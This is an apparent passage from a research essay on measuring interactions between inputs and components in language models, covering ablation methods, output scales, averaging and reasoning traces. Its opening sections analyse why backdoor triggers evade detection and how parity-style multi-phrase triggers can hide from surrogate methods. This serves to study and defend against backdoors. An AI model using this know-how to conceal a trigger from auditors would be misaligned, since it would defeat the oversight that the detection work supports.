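(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 0.37

If a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, a random sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. If the backdoor also needs a condition that holds half the time, the sample needs about 60,000 prompts to have the same chance of including both in one prompt. A planted trigger can be far rarer, since an attacker can choose a string that nobody would type by accident.

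Even with unlimited data, the interaction would be almost invisible in a global functional ANOVA. Let t = 1 if the trigger is present and c = 1 if the condition holds, and let the harmful output be tc. If t and c are independent, their interaction term is

(t − 0.0001)(c − 0.5)

Its variance is 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.25, or about 0.000025. The trigger's single effect has the same variance, so the whole backdoor has a variance of about 0.00005. If the model's ordinary behaviour has a variance of 0.25, a surrogate could miss the backdoor completely and still explain 99.98 percent of the variance.

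Ablating more combinations of components on ordinary prompts doesn't help find a backdoor. The components that detect the trigger are already in their "no trigger" state, so replacing their outputs with averages or with values from other ordinary prompts changes almost nothing. An experimenter could force components into states that ordinary text never produces, but would have to guess which states to try and would get many strange outputs unrelated to a backdoor.

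A backdoor is much easier to detect once somebody has a suspicious prompt. The experimenter can then keep or remove each of its words with probability one half, so the trigger is present in half the runs instead of one in 10,000. The variance of the same interaction term rises to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, 2,500 times as large as before. Kang and colleagues' analysis of the trolley problem is a local search of this kind, because they already knew that GPT-4o mini usually got that prompt wrong.

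Local analysis can take thousands of ablations, which is too slow to run on every prompt. Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting candidates with an activation monitor that needs little compute, then checking them with a method that needs more. Interaction analysis could then identify which words or components cause the behaviour in the remaining prompts.

### Triggers with several conditions

Some triggers are difficult to analyse even when the analyst already has a suspicious prompt. Suppose a behaviour needs ten words together and no smaller set of them has any effect. A search that starts from a blank prompt and extends only sets that have an effect will stop at the first step, because no single word has one.

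Random masks do little better, because they rarely keep all ten words, just as they rarely remove all ten copies of a redundant head. The model would show the behaviour under about five masks in 5,000, which gives a surrogate such as ProxySPEX very little to learn from.

An attacker could also hide the conditions from the average effects. For example, a model might misbehave if a trigger word is present along with an odd number of five other phrases. Suppose a suspicious prompt contains all of them. Writing x for the sign of the trigger and y₁ to y₅ for the signs of the phrases, the behaviour is

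¼ (1 + x)(1 + y₁y₂y₃y₄y₅)

ProxySPEX's decision trees can find the trigger because it has an average effect of its own. No single phrase has such an effect, and neither does any set of two, three or four phrases, so the trees have no useful split after the trigger. They would probably stop there, with a surrogate that explains a third of the variance and omits every phrase. SPEX does not assume hierarchy and could find the set of five phrases, but the other large coefficient belongs to a set of six, and SPEX can reliably identify sets of at most five.

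A much simpler test works in both examples, which is to remove one word or phrase at a time from the complete suspicious prompt. Removing any one of those involved stops the behaviour, so the experimenter can find them all with one run per word or phrase. Interactions then help to work out the rule. If removing two of the five phrases brings the behaviour back, the rule depends on an odd number of phrases being present. If removing any pair leaves the behaviour absent, the rule looks like an AND.

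Removing one word at a time fails to find the triggers if the prompt contains two that each work alone, as in an OR gate. The experimenter then has to remove words in pairs.

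## What interaction scores leave out

Running more prompts and coalitions makes an interaction score more precise, but even a score computed from every coalition depends on the scale of the output, on what replaces an ablated component, and on how we average over contexts. The score also doesn't describe how the components produce their joint effect, and most value functions cover only a single pass through the model.

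### The scale of the output

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference in favour of the right one is 0 with two components ablated, 2 with only one of them intact (whichever it is) and 4 with both intact. The components' effects on the logit difference add up exactly. The corresponding probabilities of the right answer are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. Their second difference is −0.28, which makes the components look redundant, but only because a probability can't rise above 1.

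If the logit differences are −4, −2, −2 and 0 instead, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and the second difference is +0.28. So the same additive effects on the logit difference can look like redundancy or synergy in the probabilities, depending on the starting logit difference.

The same problem occurs in medical statistics. The Cox model, a standard model of survival times, adds up the effects of risk factors on a logarithmic scale. If two factors each double a patient's hazard (the momentary risk of death), the relative hazards with neither factor, the first, the second and both are 1, 2, 2 and 4. The effects add on the log scale, but the hazards have a second difference of 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) proved that a Cox model with no interactions in the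 log hazard has them in both the hazard and the probability of survival.

For longer answers, Butler and colleagues use the perplexity of the model's original output as the value function. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If that average is 3 without either of two prompt words, and each word lowers it by 1, the perplexity is 20.1 with neither word, 7.4 with either one alone and 2.7 with both. The second difference of these perplexities is 20.1 − 7.4 − 7.4 + 2.7 = 8.0, but taking the logarithm first would make it 0.

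The size of the interventions may also help explain why two steering experiments disagree. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an additive model explained only about a third of the variance in exam accuracy. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) steered Qwen-2.5-7B with eight directions and compared the log probabilities of openings that refuse a request with those of openings that comply. An additive model explained 98.3 percent of the variance for new combinations, and adding all 28 pairwise interactions raised this by less than 0.1 percentage points. But Erramilli's interventions were small. The reported errors imply that the output's standard deviation was only about 0.04, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over such a short range.

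Logit differences are usually the better choice for studying a model's internals, because components' direct contributions to the residual stream add up on that scale, apart from the effect of the last normalisation. Probabilities and accuracy are better for measuring consequences that a logit difference can miss, such as how often a model gives a harmful answer. Erramilli points out that a change in the logit difference between two names reverses the model's preference only if the difference changes sign, and that a third word may rank above both.

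Some interactions remain under any strictly increasing change of the output scale. In an AND gate, A has an effect only when B is present, and this stays true because such a change keeps equal outputs equal and different outputs different. In an XOR gate, A raises the output without B and lowers it with B, and the change of scale preserves both directions. An experimenter can therefore check whether changing B removes or reverses A's effect. If it only makes the effect larger or smaller, the interaction may come from the choice of scale.

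### The replacement for an ablated component

Ablating many components at once can put a network in a state it never enters in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept small circuits and zero-ablated the other 71 to 95 percent of the connections between components. In models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy fell below 1 percent, compared with 14 to 68 percent under mean ablation. The ablation method also affected whether circuits did better on the group of inputs they came from. They did slightly better under resample ablation, but the advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant in any model under mean ablation.

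*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a circuit that still performs well is unlikely to owe its score to the ablation. This argument is reasonable when high performance is the evidence, but it doesn't carry over to interaction scores, because extra damage from ablation can look like an interaction. Suppose two components each add 1 to the output, but ablating both also disrupts the model and lowers the output by another 1. The output is 2 with both components intact, 1 with either one ablated, and −1 with both ablated. The second difference is −1, so the components appear redundant.

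Erramilli found a clear case of damage from ablation in a compiled Tracr model, which stores the result of a test in two coordinates, one for "true" and one for "false". Zeroing both creates a state that never occurs when the program runs, and the model then predicted worse than a constant guess. Erramilli attributes this to the ablation and not to any harmful role of the two coordinates.

Erramilli also compared mean and zero ablation on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by removing whole groups of heads (the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers). The experiment used 128 pairs of names in eight sentence patterns. The signs of the pair scores below are reversed to match the second difference.

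| Interaction | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | −1.83 | −1.68 |
| Name movers and backups | −1.08 | −1.27 |
| Backups and negative name movers | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| Gap between the two largest | 0.750 | 0.413 |
| Three-way remainder | 0.319 | 0.601 |

The three pairs ranked in the same order by interaction size under both ablations and in all eight sentence patterns, but the sizes were less stable. Zero ablation made the largest interaction 8 percent weaker and the next one 17 percent stronger, which nearly halved the gap between them. It also almost doubled the three-way remainder, the part of the joint effect that single groups and pairs don't explain.

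The effects of single groups can be even less stable. Going by Erramilli's figures, ablating the name movers alone lowers the logit difference by 0.30 under mean ablation but raises it by 0.12 under zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads, the ranking by growth in effect barely depended on the type of ablation, but the ranking by single ablation scored 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation. Subtracting the result of one ablated condition from that of another may cancel some of the distortion they share.

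It makes sense to repeat a measurement with at least two kinds of ablation and to rely mainly on the signs and rankings they share. Li and Subramani mention another option, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. Ablating only a few components at a time keeps the model closer to its normal state but misses redundancy among larger groups.

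### Interactions that cancel in an average

Suppose two components form an AND gate on half of all prompts and an OR gate on the rest. Their second difference is +1 on the AND prompts and −1 on the OR prompts, so it averages to 0, as it would for two components that never interact. In the majority vote, positive and negative differences cancelled in the same way across coalitions. Erramilli warns that an average over varied prompts can blend several mechanisms and describe none of them accurately.

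Other summaries detect the interaction, at a cost:

| Summary | Value in this example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | misses the interaction |
| Average square | 1 | loses the sign and includes noise |
| Largest and smallest values | +1 and −1 | one unusual prompt can determine them |
| A score for each prompt | +1 or −1 | produces a very large number of scores |

Random errors inflate the average square of the second differences, because squared errors can't cancel. If each second difference has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair that never interacts will have an average square of 0.25. An experimenter can remove this bias by measuring the second difference twice in each context and averaging the products of the two results, since the product of independent errors averages to zero, but this doubles the number of runs. The variance of the second difference,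 which is the average square minus the square of the average, has the same bias.

Noise also affects extremes. If the estimates for 256 contexts each have a standard error of 0.1, the largest error will typically be almost 0.3. A sample can also miss the relevant context if that context is as rare as a backdoor trigger.

Scoring each prompt separately requires no extra runs, since computing the average already involves running every prompt. But the separate scores are hard to interpret. For all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, 1,000 prompts give about ten million scores, and many will be large by chance. Averaging within groups of prompts, such as sentences with the same grammar, gives fewer and more precise scores, but positive and negative interactions can still cancel unless the groups separate them.

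When the sign of an interaction between two components depends on a third component instead of the prompt, functional ANOVA assigns the interaction to the three jointly. If the second difference of a and b is +1 with c intact and −1 with c ablated, the pair's Fourier coefficient is 0 and the triple's is 1/4. Finding this interaction requires searching triples, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 triples of attention heads.

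An average can also hide an interaction that is strong only in uncommon coalitions. On one sentence pattern, Erramilli found an interaction of −1.06 between the name movers and their backups when both groups were fully ablated. Erramilli then fitted a model to predict the effects of sampled subsets of heads. Including this interaction lowered the average error only from 0.386 to 0.377, while including the one between name movers and negative name movers lowered it to 0.259. Few of the sampled subsets came close to removing both the name movers and all their backups, so the interaction between them had little influence on the average.

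### From a score to a mechanism

Suppose the output is 1 with only component A intact, 0.5 with A and B intact, and 0 otherwise. The second difference is −0.5, because B halves A's effect. At least three parts of a transformer could produce these values:

- An MLP multiplies A's signal by 1 − b/2, where b is the strength of B's output (normally 1).
- An attention head copies A's signal from one token. B raises the attention score of another token, which carries no signal, until the head divides its attention equally between them.
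- Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed length. B writes in a different direction from A and doubles the length of the stream, so rescaling halves A's contribution.

Varying the strength of B's output can reveal differences between these mechanisms that don't appear in the four coalitions. The table gives the output with A intact. The attention values are calculated assuming that the first token's score is 10 higher without B and that B reduces this lead in proportion to the strength of its output.

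| Mechanism | B ablated | B at half strength | B at normal strength | B at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product in an MLP | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

A more direct test is to hold one part of the computation fixed. For example, if the interaction disappears when the experimenter fixes the attention weights at their values in the intact model, the interaction depends on changes in those weights. The same test works for the normalisation factor and the MLP outputs.

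*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports Shapley interactions between parts of a reasoning problem. It describes them as dependence under a chosen intervention, not as a causal mechanism.

Butler and colleagues reply that finding which combinations of inputs matter precedes and complements mechanistic work, which can then investigate how the model uses them. The same approach makes sense for components. Tracing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small by hand would be impractical, but an analyst could examine the 20 that interact most strongly. In the IOI circuit, an analyst can use an interaction score to identify an S-inhibition head and a name mover as a pair worth examining, but has to look at the attention weights to find that the first head changes where the second one attends.

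In simple cases, mathematics can identify the route through which two components interact. Khemais gives an exact formula for the interaction between an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. The MLP's input is a normalised version of the residual stream, which includes the head's output, so ablating the head also changes what the MLP computes. Components several layers apart can interact through many routes, and the formula is not enough to distinguish them.

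### Reasoning over many tokens

Most of the value functions described so far use the model's output at a single position, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. An ablation that changes one word can therefore change everything the model writes afterwards.

Researchers often avoid this by using recorded text. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patched attention heads while models processed fixed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, without generating any text. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adds up pairwise interactions over every step of a generated answer, but counts only the original prompt's words as players.

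Measuring interactions on recorded text can hide them. Suppose component A computes an intermediate result, the model writes it down, and component B later reads it to work out the answer. When the model generates freely, a correct answer requires both components, so the second difference is +1. When the model is run on recorded text, the text already contains the result even if A is ablated, so only B affects the answer and the second difference is 0.

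Interaction scores can include this kind of interaction if the value function is the probability of a correct answer when the model writes its own reasoning. Estimating this probability takes many runs. With n independent answers for each of the four coalitions, the standard error of the second difference can be as large as 1/√n. Reducing it to 0.03 can take about 1,100 answers per coalition, or 4,400 for one pair.

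*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) showed that when a model's outputs are random, Shapley values may no longer add up to the total effect if the model generates a new output each time a coalition is used. Saving one output per coalition and reusing it makes the values add up again, but a single output is still a noisy estimate of what the model usually does.

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured interactions in a model that controls a robot arm. Kim and Park divided each of 30 tasks into phases and treated each type of input (two camera views, the arm's position and the written instruction) in each phase as a player. For each coalition, they replaced the inputs that were not in it and ran the whole task again, so an early mistake could affect everything the robot saw and did later. The coalition's value was the robot's probability of success.

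They averaged each pair's second difference over 32 coalitions of the other players, then retested selected pairs on 32 new coalitions. In the retest, pairs chosen for positive interactions averaged +0.182, pairs chosen for negative ones averaged −0.066, and control pairs averaged +0.006. The retest was needed because a single pair's score could have a standard error of up to 0.18 if the runs were independent, and picking the largest scores tends to pick pairs with large errors. A task with five phases has 160 pairs of inputs from different phases, so the first round alone could take 20,480 runs. The players here are inputs, but the same procedure would work for internal components.

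In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied attention heads in a small language model that solves arithmetic word problems. They recorded each head's output at every token of a written solution, then patched these outputs into the answer position of a run without written reasoning. Patching single heads had little effect, but patching a selected set together moved the model's output towards that of the run with reasoning.

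Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads work through coordinated interaction, but many small effects that add up would give the same result. Fifty heads that each contribute 2 percent would look unimportant alone and produce the full effect together. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects would distinguish the two explanations. Their method takes about 30 seconds per token on one graphics processor, or 50 minutes for a 100-token solution. It also doesn't let the patched outputs influence the written reasoning.

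Other researchers measure dependence between the written steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step often leaves the answer correct, because the model can recover it from other steps. Because of this redundancy in the written text, the paper tests subsets of steps instead. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removes a sentence, lets the model continue many times, and measures the effect on later sentences. This measures the influence of one sentence on another, not a second difference, and the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten of the new continuations differ in meaning from the original.

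*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) divides the information that reasoning steps carry about the final answer into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Its measure identified repetitive steps at least 10 percentage points more accurately than the methods it was compared with. However, this kind of synergy can be present when the second difference is zero. In one of the paper's examples, the steps compute 3x and 2y and the answer is 3x + 2y. This counts as synergistic because neither step alone determines the answer, but the second difference is zero because the two contributions simply add. The method also analyses finished text without intervening on the model.

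None of these studies measures interactions between internal components while a language model writes its own reasoning. Researchers could start by choosing a few components from single-pass experiments and measuring their interactions both on recorded text and during free generation. The difference between the two scores would indicate how much of the interaction depends on what the model writes.
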